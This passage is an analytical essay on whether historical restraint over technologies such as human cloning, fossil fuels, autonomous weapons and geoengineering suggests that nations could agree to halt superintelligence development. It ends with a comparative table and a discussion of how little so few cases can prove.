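Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was proof that scientists could clone a mammal from an adult cell. Thirty years later, nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a baby. Many countries prohibit reproductive cloning, but there is no binding worldwide treaty against it, only a non-binding declaration on human cloning that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Grace finds it notable that countries barely pursue human genetic engineering, even though it could make them more competitive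 and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, using a tool called CRISPR, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of or suspected the project but did not warn the public. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A third edited child had been born by then.

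The norm survived He's violation, and few scientists have wanted to follow him. But its survival is weak evidence that norms can restrain valuable technologies, because people have few reasons to clone babies, and parents can already avoid most serious inherited diseases by screening embryos. The norm will face a harder test if embryo editing becomes safe enough to offer parents something they want. By 2025, American start-ups were raising money to work on embryo editing.

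The case of He Jiankui also shows how little it takes to break a norm once. With a small team and a few willing couples, he produced three children with edited genes, and the authorities acted only after the first two were born. If superintelligence were as easy to build, punishing the builder afterwards would not help.

### Carbon emissions

Governments agreed in the 1992 UN climate convention to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country choose its own target. Meanwhile, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose nearly 70%, from about 22.5 billion tonnes in 1992 to about 38 billion in 2025.

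Countries keep emitting greenhouse gases because fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, and most of the harm from one country's emissions falls on other countries and later generations. They do so openly, and outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use, so secret cheating is not the main problem for climate agreements. Forecasts of warming under current policies have fallen from more than 3 °C to about 2.8 °C since the Paris Agreement. The agreements may have helped a little, but part of the drop came from solar power becoming cheap.

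Climate change is the best historical evidence that shared belief in a danger is not enough to produce restraint. Nearly every government has accepted the danger for more than thirty years, yet emissions kept growing. But few leaders have thought their own next coal plant was likely to kill them. They believed the harm would be slow and shared by everybody, and each could still gain by adding to it.

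### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

Since 2013, governments have been discussing autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start working out rules, with two years to do it. They did not decide whether the rules would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

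The 128 countries in this forum decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Russia's objections to the procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook.

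The objections in Geneva came from countries that make the weapons and expect to benefit from them. An agreement on superintelligence would not need 128 countries at the start, and the United States and China could negotiate elsewhere, but a smaller forum would not remove the motive to object.

### Technologies that people declined to pursue

Some treaties have failed, but Grace's 2022 essay argues that people commonly slow technologies out of caution, and lists examples from nuclear energy, fracking and genetically modified food. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Researchers who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms organised a moratorium on some of their own experiments, then wrote rules for the work at the Asilomar conference in 1975.

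Neglect can hold back valuable technologies too. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they act against are weaker than most of us think.

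AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* looks closely at geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even most small experiments. American safety rules made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Trials that infected volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first such trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

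These examples are weaker evidence of restraint if nobody could have captured the benefit. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone might have expected to capture substantial value but gave it up because of harm to others. But a country that paid to cool the planet could not charge other countries for it, and Pfizer would not have earned much more by finishing its vaccine a month earlier. The project calls this the biggest reason to doubt its own conclusion. Its researchers do not know whether the real temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. They also expect companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

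The most useful finding for AI is about social norms. An executive who built a nuclear reactor without a licence would be ruined, however cheap its electricity, and regulators have little reason to be lenient, because people blame them for accidents and rarely thank them for approvals. Norms can also collapse quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years. AI research has never had such a taboo, and many people have already built careers in the field.

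Maas has collected more unusual examples. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft, and the Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet. Maas argues that historians undercount such cases because abandoned weapons get less attention than those that exist. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

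Some of Maas's cases may have simpler explanations. He attributes the decline of electric cars after 1900 partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel much further. He says many of his about 160 candidate cases need much more investigation. He also admits that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier. Nuclear aircraft would have earned nothing until they flew, whereas AI companies can sell every intermediate model. According to the LessWrong post *Restricting dangerous research*, commercial use had already complicated American export controls on cryptography by the 1960s, because banks and other businesses needed strong encryption.

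### Comparing the cases

| Case | Did the people who had to act believe in the danger? | Benefit given up | Could others see cheating? | Parties that mattered | Did restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Many Americans did; Stalin apparently did not | Very large | Only with inspections that Stalin opposed | Two | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes | Small for most countries, large for some | Often, but sometimes late | Dozens | Mostly |
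| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Partly | Small for the United States; larger in Soviet eyes | Hardly | A few great powers at first | Not in the Soviet Union; mostly elsewhere |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes | Small | Yes, from the air | A few dozen producing countries | Yes |
| Human cloning and gene editing | Yes, though many objected on moral grounds | Small so far | Usually only after a birth | Any country with skilled clinics | Almost entirely |
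| Carbon emissions, since 1992 | Yes | Very large | Mostly | A few dozen large emitters | No |
| Autonomous weapons, since 2013 | Governments disagree | Large for arms producers | Hardly | A handful of military powers | No binding rules yet |

Restraint seems more likely when people agree that a technology is dangerous. Of the four cases in which most of the relevant people accepted the danger, restraint held mostly or fully in three. It failed with Stalin, who did not fear the bomb, and with later Soviet leaders, who thought germ weapons were worth having.

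But the size of the benefit explains the results at least as well. Countries held back when they had little to give up, as with CFCs and cloning, but not when they had a lot to give up, as with fossil fuels and the first atomic bombs. CNAS looked at a much larger set of cases and similarly finds that a weapon's military value matters most, and that many successful bans cover weapons that were not very effective. Poison gas is one exception. It is useful even when it kills nobody, because soldiers fight badly in gas masks, yet most countries still refrain from using it. CNAS attributes this to the suffering that gas causes and the fear that enemies would retaliate with gas.

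The more a leader fears superintelligence, the less valuable it looks to them, whereas a coal plant produces electricity whether or not its owner worries about the climate. For a leader who is sure superintelligence would kill everyone, the decision resembles the one about CFCs, but for one who is only moderately worried, it is closer to the one about coal or the bomb. History therefore gives some support to the claim that rivals would stop if they were frightened enough, and rather less to the claim that moderate worry would be enough.

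None of the cases tests this directly, because no government in them thought merely building the technology would probably kill its own people. Nuclear war comes closest. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers, and within a year they set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. Neither has used a nuclear weapon against the other. But both kept building bombs because they thought owning them made an attack less likely.

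### How closely superintelligence resembles them

The Baruch Plan is the closest match on the other questions. It involved two powers that distrusted each other, a great advantage at stake, and inspections that one side found intolerable. Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons AI looks harder to control. Private companies are developing it, its uses are spread across the economy, and it is harder for outsiders to check than nuclear activity. A country that can already retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but AI's strategic value has no such obvious limit. The danger was also easier to picture in 1946, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

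Some differences favour an agreement today. Zaidi and Dafoe think the great powers now know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and that their interests conflict less completely. An agreement then would have required the United States to surrender a weapon it already had, whereas nobody has a superintelligence yet. But the companies closest to building one would have to give up more with each year an agreement is delayed.

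AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that restrictions on other technologies have not led to a global police state, in response to the fear that a long ban on AI progress would require one. But those restrictions could tolerate violations. AI Impacts concedes elsewhere that two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. Rules that worked as well for AI as they have for nuclear power might therefore not be enough.

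### How much so few cases can prove

A small table makes it easy to find patterns that aren't there. Suppose coin tosses decided the first six outcomes in the table and the answers to five yes-or-no questions about each case. Each question would have a 7 in 64 chance, or 11%, of matching the outcome in at least five of the six cases. Someone who tried all five questions without a theory would have a 44% chance of finding at least one that matched this well by luck.

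The cases are not a random sample either. They are famous because they succeeded or failed dramatically, and several influenced one another. Their outcomes are also debatable. If the Non-Proliferation Treaty counts as a failure because nine countries have the bomb, belief in the danger predicts success much less well. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case whose outcome one large shock might have changed, so they recommend studying how its participants formed their beliefs and made decisions instead of relying on how it ended.

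Countries have given up technologies that were useful to them, and rivals have kept agreements without trusting each other, so the claim that restraint requires a change in human nature is false. But people who agree about a danger do not always act on it, as thirty years of climate diplomacy show. No past case comes close to showing that governments could keep every capable country and company from building something valuable for decades without a single failure.
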